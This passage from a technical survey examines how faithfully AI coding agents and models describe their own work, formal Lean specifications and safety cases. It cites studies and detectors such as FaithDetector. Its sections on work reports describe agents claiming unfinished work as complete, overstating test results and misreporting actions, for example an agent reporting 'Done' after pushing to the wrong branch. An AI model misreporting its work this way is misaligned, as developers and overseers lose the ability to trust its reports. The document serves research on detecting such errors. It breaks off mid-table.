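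The order of edits and tests matters because a test result applies only to the code that the agent tested. If the agent edited the program again after the tests passed, the record no longer supports "all 48 tests pass", even if they would still pass. When an agent marks its own work as verified, *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) counts the mark as supported only if a relevant check ran after the final change to the source code. The mark was unsupported in 22 of 510 runs under one set-up and 32 of 510 under another. These counts are rough because a single AI assistant reviewed the records.

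### A faithful report can describe failed work

An agent's success at a task is separate from the faithfulness of its report. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine models 69 long programming tasks, each divided into steps, and graded the steps with hidden tests. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent said in its final report that the step was complete and named no shortcoming. Of all the steps reported this way, 57% had failed, compared with 65% of steps overall, so a claim of completion was little evidence of success. The failure rate for steps reported this way was 26% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 82% for Grok 4.7.

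These figures don't measure whether an agent's report is faithful. In one task, Claude Fable 5.1 built a program for laying out web pages that passed every test the model had been given but failed the hidden ones. It would have been faithful to report that the program passed those tests, but reporting that it met the whole specification would have gone beyond the evidence. An agent can also fail a task completely and describe the failure accurately.

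An agent's confident report of success can mislead a model judging its work. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, asked five judge models whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. No judge scored above 0.65 at separating false claims of success from real successes, where 0.5 is chance. Confident phrases such as "successfully updated" made the judges more likely to accept that the task was complete, whether or not it was. Most of the prompts included the output of the agents' tools, so giving a judge that output isn't enough. The judges were older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they had to give one verdict on the whole task instead of checking each claim.

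### Scoring pull request descriptions

Agents also describe their work in pull requests, which a project's maintainers accept or reject. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, studied 23,247 of them by five agents: GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code, Devin and Cursor. They gave each description a score between 0 and 1:

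score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × files + 0.3 × task

*Scope* measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. *Files* measures whether the kinds of file it mentions, such as tests, changed. *Task* measures whether the description's wording suits the type of job, such as a bug fix. A score below 0.61 counts as a mismatch. The three invented cases below show what the formula can and can't detect, with each part scored 0 or 1 for simplicity.

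| Pull request | Scope | Files | Task | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The description promises new tests, but no test file changed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | Yes |
| The description gives a 200 ms limit, but the code sets 500 ms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | No |
| A short, accurate description of a large change uses unusual wording | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | Yes |

The formula flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. The rate was 8.7% for Copilot, 4.5% for Cursor and under 1% for the other three agents.

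To test the formula, two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand, with high agreement (a kappa of 0.89). The formula had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.55. These figures are consistent with the formula catching 23 of 42 clear mismatches and raising eight false alarms. The researchers also used hand-labelled examples to choose the 0.61 cut-off, so the results may be slightly better than they would be on new data.

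The researchers then read 974 pull requests, including the 600 above, and sorted the 432 with a partial or clear mismatch by type. The most common type, at 45.4%, was a description of changes the agent had not made. Another 22.0% understated the extent of the change, and 18.8% contained placeholder or incomplete text. Many of the 974 were chosen because the formula had flagged them, so the sample overrepresents the types it can detect.

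### Why a mismatch may not cause rejection

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Much of this gap comes from one agent, Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests and had only eight of those accepted. The gap is therefore not enough to show that bad descriptions make reviewers trust agents less.

| Pull requests | Accepted if flagged | Accepted if not flagged |
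|---|---|---|
| All five agents | 28.3% | 80.0% |
| Copilot | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Codex | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| All except Copilot | 62% | 82% |

Without Copilot, the gap shrinks from about 52 percentage points to about 20. Copilot's pull requests are also accepted less often in general. In a larger selection from the same collection, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026, *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*) found that maintainers accepted 43.0% of Copilot's pull requests and 82.6% of Codex's. They warn that such differences may reflect the kinds of task each agent receives or the habits of the projects.

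The way Copilot works may explain both the mismatches and the rejections. According to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, Copilot opens a pull request as soon as it receives a job, before it has changed any code. The first title used to be the user's own request (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent uses better branch names and pull request titles*, 2025). If the job then stalls, the pull request describes a change it doesn't contain. Maintainers would reject it because it contains no useful code, however well the description was written. Gong and colleagues don't report how many flagged pull requests were abandoned in this way, but they advise reviewers to check for empty changes and for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it".

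They also ran a regression that accounted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. Flagged pull requests were still less likely to be accepted, so the mix of agents doesn't fully explain the difference. But the regression didn't account for whether the code worked or whether the agent had finished, and either could affect both the description and the decision. An experiment could isolate the description's effect by showing reviewers the same code with either an accurate or an inaccurate description.

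### Agents' descriptions compared with people's

Two other studies of the same collection found that agents' descriptions match their changes about as well as people's do. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 accepted pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared 647 by agents with 571 by people, including rejected ones. It looked separately at the messages attached to *commits*, the individual saved changes that make up a pull request. The table gives median similarity scores.

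| Study | Texts compared | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ogenrwot and Businge | Description and code, by shared words | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Ogenrwot and Businge | Description and code, by meaning (CodeBERT) | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Pham and Ghaleb | Commit message and code | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Pham and Ghaleb | Description and commit messages | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents describe single commits better than people do but summarise whole pull requests slightly worse. However, the last row compares one description with other descriptions of the same work, not with the code, so an agent that repeated a false claim across them would score well.

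These results are compatible with those of Gong and colleagues. Ogenrwot and Businge left out rejected pull requests, and so excluded most pull requests of the kind that Gong and colleagues flagged. Similarity scores also barely change when a single detail is wrong, as the first section showed. The studies therefore show that agents usually describe the right change, but not that every claim about it is correct.

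### What agents get wrong about their own work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checks individual claims against the record, using SWE-chat, a public collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. It starts from errors found in an earlier study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 20,574 sessions for problems that developers complained about. Of those problems, 22.6% involved an agent misreporting its work. That share grew over time, even as problems of all kinds became less frequent.

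Yang and colleagues kept only cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They sorted the 339 claims they could classify into four categories and eleven subtypes. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims belong to two categories.

| Category | Share | Subtypes, with number of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Unfinished work called complete (110); promised behaviour that fails under some condition (71); a partial result treated as proof that something works (56) | A plugin "should start normally" because it had passed a test with a simulated client |
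| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Results of checks (21); actions (13); quantities (11) | The report counted 14 items on a to-do list that had ten |
| Faulty explanations | 12.4% | Unsupported causes (25); incorrect technical rules (17) | The report blamed one component for silent audio, but no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Wrong object (13); wrong version or state (12); wrong source (3) | A service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check concerned an older version |

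Many of these reports described real work. For example, the simulated test of the plugin passed, but when the user tried the plugin in the real program, it hung. A faithful report would have said that the simulated test passed and that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real program.

Because every case needed a complaint and an admission, the percentages cover only errors that users noticed. Users easily discover that a supposedly finished feature doesn't work, but they may never question a wrong explanation. Overstated success could therefore make up less than 69.3% of all errors in work reports.

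### A case in which the tests passed

One case shows why a checker needs the record as well as the code. A contributor had proposed a change from a *fork*, a personal copy of a project's code. The pull request took its code from one *branch* of that fork, a branch being a separately named line of changes. It conflicted with other changes to the project, and the agent's job was to resolve this. It went as follows:

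1. The agent merged the changes.
2. It ran 225 tests, and all of them passed.
3. It pushed (uploaded) the result to a new branch in the main project.
4. It reported "Done".

The pull request hadn't changed, because it still took its code from the contributor's fork. The user noticed it still showed conflicts and challenged the report. The agent tried another branch name, which made no difference, and then found it had been pushing to the wrong copy of the project. It pushed the merged code to the fork and confirmed that the pull request now contained that code and had no conflicts.

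A reviewer who read the merged code would have found nothing wrong with it, and the tests would have passed again if rerun. The upload had also succeeded. The error appears only when someone compares the upload's destination with the branch that the pull request uses. Yang and colleagues classify this as unfinished work reported as complete.

Resolving such an error took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity in the 286 cases that the researchers could trace to the end. The means were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer.

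### How often reports contain an unfaithful claim

To estimate how common these errors are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 435 sessions and took one work report from each. One researcher labelled the reports and another verified the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established. The absence of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful.

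In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was unfaithful. Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. The true share may be higher, because the researchers couldn't resolve some claims and didn't extract every claim from every report.

The sample has other limits. The developers chose to publish their sessions, and the logs may leave out abandoned work. Tang and colleagues report that Claude models wrote about 95% of the SWE-chat responses they annotated, and that the sessions date from January to April 2026. The rate may differ for other companies' agents or newer models.

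### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a checker that uses GPT-6 Astra. It receives the complete report and the record of everything relevant that happened before it. It doesn't see the user's later complaints or the agent's admissions, which would give away the answer. It then works in three steps:

1. List the checkable claims in the report.
2. Compare each one with the record, using the four categories as a guide. For a claim that work is complete, FaithDetector checks which parts of the job the agent finished. For a test result, it checks which version the agent tested.
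3. Label each claim faithful or unfaithful, and give the evidence and the reasons.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They tested both methods on 2,356 labelled claims from 409 of the reports. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Result | Plain request | FaithDetector |
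|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 289 | 421 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 78 | 42 |
| Precision | 78.75% | 90.93% |
| Recall | 59.71% | 86.98% |
| Macro-F1 | 80.42% | 93.06% |

FaithDetector caught more errors than the plain request and raised fewer false alarms. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down. The code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector flagged the claim, but the plain request didn't.

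The comparison doesn't show that the four categories caused the improvement, because FaithDetector also had to give a verdict on every claim it listed, while the plain request let the model mention a few problems and stop. Testing a version that judges every claim without the categories would isolate their effect. FaithDetector's recall may also be lower in practice, because the test left out errors in claims that nobody had extracted for labelling.

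One of FaithDetector's false alarms involved `npm install`, a command that downloads the software packages a JavaScript program needs. An agent reported that the command had created `package-lock.json`, a file that lists the exact version of each package. According to the record, the file didn't exist beforehand and the command succeeded, but the agent never checked whether the file existed afterwards. FaithDetector flagged the claim as unconfirmed. The human labellers accepted it because the command normally creates that file.

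Evaluators can avoid such disputes by deciding in advance which effects of a successful command an agent may report without checking them separately. Requiring separate confirmation of every effect would flag many claims that are almost certainly true. But the rule shouldn't be too loose. In the pull request case, the upload command also succeeded, but that didn't show that the code had reached the right place.

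### Why 1.7% and 37.24% are not rival estimates

The two main rates measure different things, so they are not a low and a high estimate of the same quantity.

| | Gong and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Title and description of a pull request | Report to a developer during a work session |
| Compared with | The code change and the type of task | The code change and the record of actions |
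| What counts | A poor match overall | One unfaithful claim anywhere in the report |
| Partial mismatches | Count as matches | Count if any claim is unfaithful |
| Detection | A formula | People reading the record |
| Agents | Five, from December 2024 to July 2025 | Mostly Claude models, from January to April 2026 |
| Rate | 1.7% of descriptions | 37.24% of reports |

The same piece of work could count as a match in the first study and as unfaithful in the second. If an agent changes the right files and describes the change well, but falsely claims to have run tests, its description can still score full marks under the first study's formula. In the second study, a person reading the list of commands would label that one claim unfaithful, and the whole report would count towards the 37.24%.

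The errors the formula missed don't explain most of the difference. In the hand-labelled sample of 600, it missed 19 clear mismatches among the 569 descriptions it didn't flag. If it missed the same share in the full collection, the corrected rate would be about 4.6%. Even that may be too high, because the sample seems to contain more low-scoring descriptions than the full collection.

The error rate also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per report. In the FaithDetector test, about 21% of claims were unfaithful, but 37.24% of reports contained at least one unfaithful claim. The gap would be wider if errors didn't tend to cluster in the same reports.

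A third study shows how much the rate depends on which errors are counted. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, then compared the coding agents' final reports with their records. In 9 of 61 reports (15%), the records contradicted the agent's claim to have completed something. The records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure. The study counted only false claims of completion, so it would leave out a report with a wrong explanation or an unsupported cause, which Yang and colleagues' rules would count as unfaithful.

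## Checking plain-language descriptions of formal specifications

A *formal specification* states what a system must do in a language with exact rules, so that a program can check claims about it. One such language is Lean, which Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls the most popular of its kind among mathematicians. The valve requirement could look like this in Lean:

```
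∀ t, pressure t > 8 ∧ ¬ maintenance t →
  ∃ s, t ≤ s ∧ s ≤ t + 200 ∧ closed s
```

The variables `t` and `s` are times in milliseconds. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "implies". In plain language, whenever the pressure exceeds 8 bar outside maintenance mode, the valve is closed at some moment within the next 200 ms.

### What a proof checker guarantees

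Lean is also a *proof checker*. If an engineer writes a proof that a control program meets this requirement, Lean's small trusted core checks every step, and other programs can recheck the proof independently, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean*. An accepted proof establishes the formal statement, but Lean doesn't check the plain-language version, so the proof still passes if a model wrongly describes the limit as 500 ms.

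Lean also doesn't check whether a description of how the proof works is accurate. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) points out that Lean accepts any valid proof of a statement. The formal proof may therefore use a different argument from the one in the prose.

A well-formed statement can still express the wrong claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The post's version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any proof of it.

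### Statements that sound alike

Swapping "for every" and "there is" changes the valve requirement completely:

```
∃ s, ∀ t, pressure t > 8 ∧ ¬ maintenance t →
  t ≤ s ∧ s ≤ t + 200 ∧ closed s
```

A model might describe either version as "there is a moment, within 200 ms of the pressure exceeding 8 bar outside maintenance mode, when the valve is closed". Suppose the pressure exceeds 8 bar once, and again ten seconds later. The original lets the valve close once for each event, but the swapped version requires a single moment within 200 ms of both, which is impossible.

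That mistake would come to light when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give three Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (such as an interval with its endpoints) attains its maximum:

| Lean version, in words | Result |
|---|---|
| If the set isn't empty, it has a point x where f(x) is at least f(y) for every y in the set | Faithful |
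| The same, without the condition that the set isn't empty | False, because an empty set has no points |
| If the set isn't empty, then for every y in it there is a point x where f(x) is at least f(y) | Always true, because x can be y itself |

Lean would accept a proof of the last version, which says nothing about a maximum.

A definition can mislead even a reader who understands every symbol. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a textbook statement that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean version looks the same, but Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity. One of the two judge models and one of three human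 reviewers gave the Lean version 10 out of 10.

### Which findings carry over

Most studies in this area cover *autoformalisation*, in which a model translates prose into formal language. Their methods for comparing the two texts also work for descriptions written from a formal text, because the comparison doesn't depend on which text came first. The error rates don't carry over, because writing valid Lean is difficult in itself, partly because research-level proofs often depend on concepts that Mathlib lacks, as Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AIProver*. A model that describes an existing formal text doesn't have to supply those concepts.

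The standard also differs. Autoformalisation studies usually want the two texts to be equivalent, meaning that each entails the other. A description needs only one of those directions to be faithful:

- If the formal statement entails the description, every claim in the description has support.
- If the description entails the formal statement, the description leaves nothing out.

A summary that fails only in the second direction may simply be short, so an evaluator should report the two directions separately.

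### Why compiling says little

A formal statement *compiles* if Lean accepts it as well formed. Compiling, like fluency in prose, is a poor sign that the statement and its description match. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) collected about 52,000 theorems, definitions, proofs, examples and exercises from 103 graduate textbooks and used models to translate the statements and definitions into Lean.

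| System and material | Compiled | Compiled and judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Kimina 7B, statements | 27.3% | 2.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, statements | 21.7% | 7.8% |
| ReForm 8B, statements | 19.0% | 9.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, definitions | 28.5% | 16.7% |

Kimina's statements compiled most often, but it produced less than a quarter as many correct ones as ReForm. On the roughly 700 items that depend on the longest chains of earlier definitions, the best result was 2.6%.

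The accuracy of the last column depends on its judge, a model called CriticLean. To test such judges, Patel and colleagues labelled 200 translations by hand. CriticLean judged 80% of the definitions and 75% of the statements correctly, compared with 83% and 86% on two earlier test sets of easier mathematics. GPT-5.2 did better, at 86% and 80%, with a prompt containing examples from the same textbooks, but the researchers chose CriticLean because it was open and cheaper. Its mistakes matter most for weak systems. For example, CriticLean passed 8.4% of Kimina's compiling statements. Even if none of those statements were faithful, a judge that wrongly passed 8.4% of unfaithful statements would produce the same figure.

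With stronger systems, the judge can make the opposite mistake and reject correct translations. Zhang and colleagues used 227 statements from university textbooks and accepted a translation if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored it at least 9 out of 10. In a random sample of 59 translations by another system, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 91.5% of the time. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the rule accepted translations for only 57.7%. People reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected, and confirmed real errors in 54 of them.

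The pattern reversed with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, whose results show that an old judge can make a good model look much worse than it is. Their translations compiled for 94% and 96% of the statements, but GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of them in total. A review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found real errors in only four of the 54. Most of the others were correct translations in an unusual form, or came from textbook statements that were faulty or ambiguous. Claude was reviewing some of its own work, and in a test against human labels the same review had missed about one error in six. But part of the finding doesn't depend on this review, because Lean proved that nine pairs of translations were equivalent although GPT-5.2 had graded the two translations in each pair differently.

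### Translating back

To check a description by *back-translation*, an evaluator asks a model that hasn't seen the original to turn the description into formal language, then compares the two formal statements. Autoformalisation studies, which check translations from prose into formal language, turn the formal statement back into prose and compare the two pieces of prose. In a test by Mohammad and Sheikh, this method caught 58.9% of wrong translations with a false-alarm rate of 3%, while a judge model that compared the prose with the Lean statement directly caught 63.3%.

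The translator can also repair a bad description without anyone noticing. If a description of the maximum theorem leaves out the condition that the set isn't empty, a model trained on the theorem may restore it, and the two formal versions will match. Unfamiliar material is a safer test because the translator is less likely to fill in what the description omits.

A big advantage of comparing two formal statements rather than prose is that Lean can check a proof that each implies the other. Such a proof shows that the two statements are equivalent, but failing to find one doesn't show that they differ. Zhang and colleagues searched automatically for equivalence proofs for 183 pairs of translations that their judges had accepted. They found proofs for all 46 pairs written in the same form, but for only 67 of the 137 written differently. The other 70 pairs may also be equivalent.

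### Testing consequences

The evaluator can instead derive consequences from the description and check whether the formal statement entails them, much as a programmer might write tests from a function's documentation. Suppose a model describes the valve requirement without mentioning maintenance mode. The description then implies that at 9 bar in maintenance mode the valve closes within 200 ms. The formal statement doesn't entail that, so the description is too strong.

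Mohammad and Sheikh automate this for translations from prose:

1. A program makes altered copies of the prose, for example by dropping a condition or swapping two quantifiers ("for every" and "there is").
2. A model writes consequences that hold for the original prose but not for an altered copy, or the other way round.
3. A model translates the consequences into Lean.
4. Lean gets up to 30 seconds to prove each one from the formal statement.
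5. The method compares the results with those expected from the prose and flags the statement if too many differ.

They tested it on about 2,100 pairs of prose and Lean, more than half of which had planted errors. The table shows the share of errors caught at a false-alarm rate of about 3%, overall and for three of the four main error types.

| Method | All errors | Quantifier errors | Dropped conditions | Wrong types of object |
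|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag statements that don't compile | 11% | 7% | 5% | 31% |
| Flag statements that Lean can't prove | 41% | 46% | 62% | 18% |
| Back-translation | 59% | 66% | 61% | 40% |
| Judge model | 63% | 74% | 67% | 42% |
| Consequence tests | 90% | 94% | 93% | 66% |

Consequence tests also agreed with experts on 384 translations with natural errors (a kappa of 0.77) almost as closely as the experts agreed with each other (0.81). A judge model's agreement with the experts was 0.58. In 63% of the tests' false alarms, the cause was Lean running out of time on a proof. The tests used 8 to 26 times as much compute as compiling.

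The paper's abstract mistakenly gives the 41% as the result for compiling, and its counts of pairs don't add up to the stated total. One of its failure cases is also more serious than the paper suggests. In the prose version, a map between two groups never sends two different elements to the same place if it sends only the neutral element to the neutral element. The Lean version replaced groups with monoids, in which elements needn't have inverses, and it passed the tests. This change makes the theorem false, though Mohammad and Sheikh treat it as a difference in convention that no consequence could reveal. For example, adding the two natural numbers in a pair sends only (0, 0) to 0, but sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. The method failed because nobody generated a test using such a map, which could have exposed the error.

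Starting from a trusted formal statement avoids this gap. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) breaks each intended statement into smaller ones, called *shadows*, and uses Lean to prove that together they are equivalent to it. For a requirement that a valve closes and an alarm sounds under certain conditions, the shadows could be "the valve closes" and "the alarm sounds", each under those same conditions. A new statement passes only if it implies every shadow and the shadows together imply it.

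Han and colleagues built shadows for 178 problems at postgraduate level or above, taking about ten minutes for each. Six set-ups of coding agents produced translations, and two experts judged the ones that compiled. The published rates correspond to 43 correct translations and 199 wrong ones.

| Method | Correct translations accepted, out of 43 | Wrong translations accepted, out of 199 | Agreement with experts |
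|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything that compiles | 43 | 199 | 17.8% |
| Majority of nine votes by three judge models | 4 | 13 | 78.5% |
| Equivalence proof against one reference | 8 | 12 | 80.6% |
| Shadows | 40 | 0 | 98.8% |

The agreement figures for the judges and the equivalence proofs look good only because most translations were wrong, so rejecting every translation would have scored 82.2%. The equivalence proofs missed errors because they compared only the final statement, not the definitions leading up to it. Judge models did far better on short undergraduate statements, where they accepted 89% of the correct translations, so a judge that works on simple formal statements may fail on long ones.

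An evaluator checking a description already has the trusted formal statement and only needs to split it into shadows. The evaluator can then use the shadows as a list of facts to find what the description omits. Running the Lean checks on the description would still require translating it back into Lean first, and a translation mistake could look like a mistake in the description.

### Matching phrases to formal parts

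None of these tests shows which words are wrong. A judge model can narrow it down with a checklist. *FaithSieve* (2026) prompts the judge to check separately whether the two texts have the same objects, the same direction of implication, the same order of quantifiers and the same negations. A statement has to pass on each critical point as well as overall, so a good average can't make up for one swapped quantifier.

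Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, go further and link each phrase to the matching piece of the formal text. Applied to the valve, the links might look like this:

| Phrase in the description | Part of the formal statement | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "the valve is closed within 200 ms" | `∃ s, t ≤ s ∧ s ≤ t + 200 ∧ closed s` | Faithful |
| None | `¬ maintenance t` | Unfaithful |
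| "when pressure exceeds 8 bar" | `pressure t > 8` | Undecidable without the definition of `pressure` |

The last label is needed because the formal statement gives no unit for the 8. Only the definition of `pressure` can show whether it is in bar.

Four experts linked 460 pairs of prose and Lean in this way, marking 4,982 links, of which 750 were unfaithful. Eight models then attempted the same task, given the surrounding definitions. GPT-6 Astra was the best at finding defects. Verdicts on whole statements, worked out from its links, had a balanced accuracy of 93.1%. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective statements, and in 4.5% of those with two or more. Part of the shortfall comes from the scoring, which credits a model with one defect when it reports two as a single finding. Even so, the models on average missed nearly two thirds of the defects in all three runs. An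 evaluator should run the check again after correcting the errors a judge reports.

Feng and colleagues also removed the surrounding text from 146 pairs, which made 85 of them undecidable. GPT-6 Astra labelled only 28.2% of those 85 as undecidable. It usually gave a definite verdict based on one reading, although it judged both possible readings correctly in 96.9% of cases when the missing text was restored. A judge of formal statements therefore needs the definitions as well as the statement, and offering "undecidable" as an answer in the prompt won't make up for leaving them out.

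People miss such dependencies too. In one of the paper's examples, a textbook says early on that its theorems cover both real and complex numbers. A widely used, expert-curated test set included a later theorem from the book, but its Lean version covered only complex numbers until other experts corrected it.

### OpenAI's mathematics papers

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model, about 45% of them with Lean code. It has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. When a paper has Lean code, readers still need to know which statement Lean checked. According to Xena, the Lean code for about 38 of 290 results doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code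 covered every main theorem, and this code doesn't support a summary saying that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

A reader first finds the main statement in the code and compares it with the one in the paper. Xena says this is usually easy for someone who knows Lean, but that nobody has yet done it systematically for the OpenAI papers. The comparison becomes hard when the statement relies on definitions that Mathlib lacks. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of additional code. The company Axiom used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of the Lean statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones.

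In that case, Xena considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. A wrong definition of one group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false. The same argument doesn't work for the always-true version of the maximum theorem, because the error in that statement makes it easy to prove.

### Software specifications

Language models also describe formal specifications of software. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,300 specifications in TLA+, a language for systems with many parts running at once. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote two descriptions of every specification. Models then wrote new specifications from some of these descriptions. A program called a *model checker* searched every state each new specification could reach for violations of the properties required of the original.

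On 100 specifications, the strongest model wrote valid TLA+ 87% of the time, but only 16% of its specifications passed the model checker. The pass rate rose to 26% when the model also received the names the checker expected. This task is in effect a back-translation test, but it tests the descriptions poorly, because a failure may come from the model that wrote the new specification, or from a wrong name, rather than from the description.

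A property can also pass without telling the evaluator much. The rule "if pressure exceeds 8 bar, the valve closes" passes if the pressure in the specification always stays below 8 bar. When Bisharat and colleagues counted only passes in which the system did something and the property ruled something out, the average pass rate fell from 10.0% to 1.7%. A description that says a specification "guarantees" the valve will close can pass a check for the same reason. The evaluator should therefore confirm that the pressure can exceed 8 bar in the specification, and that the model checker reports a violation when someone deliberately stops the valve from closing.

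## Checking safety cases that models write or summarise

A safety case sets out the argument that a real system is safe. Most such arguments are written in ordinary language and rest on test results and judgement, so a program cannot check them step by step as it can a formal proof. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) mention in *LLMs as Judges* that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Few people will read all of that, so many will rely on a summary.

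### The parts of a safety case

Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Here is a small invented case for the shut-off valve, written as text:

```
G1 (goal): The shut-off system is acceptably safe for this pipeline.
   C1 (context): The pipeline is indoors, at 15 to 25 °C.
   A1 (assumption): Staff empty the pipeline before
                    selecting maintenance mode.
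   S1 (strategy): Show that the system detects high pressure
                  and closes the valve in time.
      G2 (goal): The controller detects any pressure above 8 bar.
         Sn1 (evidence): Controller test record
      G3 (goal): Outside maintenance mode, the valve closes
                 within 200 ms when pressure exceeds 8 bar.
         Sn2 (evidence): Valve test report, 50 of 50 trials at 20 °C
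```

A *goal* is a claim the case must justify. A *strategy* explains how smaller goals together support a larger one, and *evidence*, which GSN calls a "solution", supports the goals at the bottom. *Context* states where a goal applies, and an *assumption* is a claim the case relies on without justifying. In a GSN diagram, arrows with black heads lead from a goal to its support, and those with white heads to its context and assumptions. A hollow diamond marks a goal that still lacks support.

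### Four separate checks

A safety case written by a model is a description of the system. When a model summarises an existing case, the case is the artefact and the summary is the description. Together, the two situations require four checks.

| Check | What to compare | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case describe the system correctly? | The case and the system | The real pipeline runs outdoors |
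| Does each cited item say what the claim needs? | Each goal and its evidence | The test report covers another type of valve |
| Does the argument follow? | Each goal and the goals below it | The valve closes in time but leaks |
| Does the summary keep the assumptions and limits? | The summary and the case | The summary leaves out the temperature range |

A safety case can be logical and still describe the system wrongly, and nobody could find that kind of mistake by studying the argument alone. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) gives an example in which an engineer asks a model whether a car's automatic braking is safe at night. The model answers that infrared sensors make it safe, but the car has none.

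Evidence can be genuine and still be too weak for its goal. G3 is the claim that the valve closes within 200 ms, and the report records that it did so in all 50 trials. If the valve closed late 5.8% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no late closures in 50 independent trials, because 0.942⁵⁰ is about 0.05. The trials therefore can't rule out a failure rate of several per cent, even at 20 °C.

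Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, sorts evidence about AI agents by the strength of claim it can support. The same four types apply to the valve:

| Type of evidence | A claim it could support |
|---|---|
| Exact | The controller can't reopen the valve above 8 bar, because a mechanical lock prevents it |
| Named test suite | The valve closed in time in these 50 trials |
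| Risk bound | Under the test conditions, at most 6% of closures are late |
| Descriptive | The average closing time was 140 ms |

Huang then labels each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. G3 would get the second label, which is useful because a model can easily write "the tests show that" about evidence that is relevant to a claim but doesn't establish it. In Huang's data, four methods together flagged 407 of 456 recorded runs of a customer-service agent. Huang doesn't treat the other 49 as evidence of compliance, since the methods may have missed something.

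A reviewer checks whether the argument follows by looking for *defeaters*, doubts that would undermine a claim if justified. For example, G1 could be false even if G2 and G3 are true, because a valve that closes in time can still leak. This check applies to the safety case rather than to a summary of it, since an accurate summary of a weak argument is still faithful.

### A summary that drops an operating condition

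Suppose a model summarises the valve's case like this:

> The shut-off system is acceptably safe. The controller detects any pressure above 8 bar. Outside maintenance mode, the valve then closes within 200 ms, as it did in all 50 trials.

A checker that looks up each sentence of the summary will find matching words in G1, G2, G3 and Sn2, and may pass every sentence even though the summary omits three limits that are in the safety case.

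| Missing from the summary | What a reader might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
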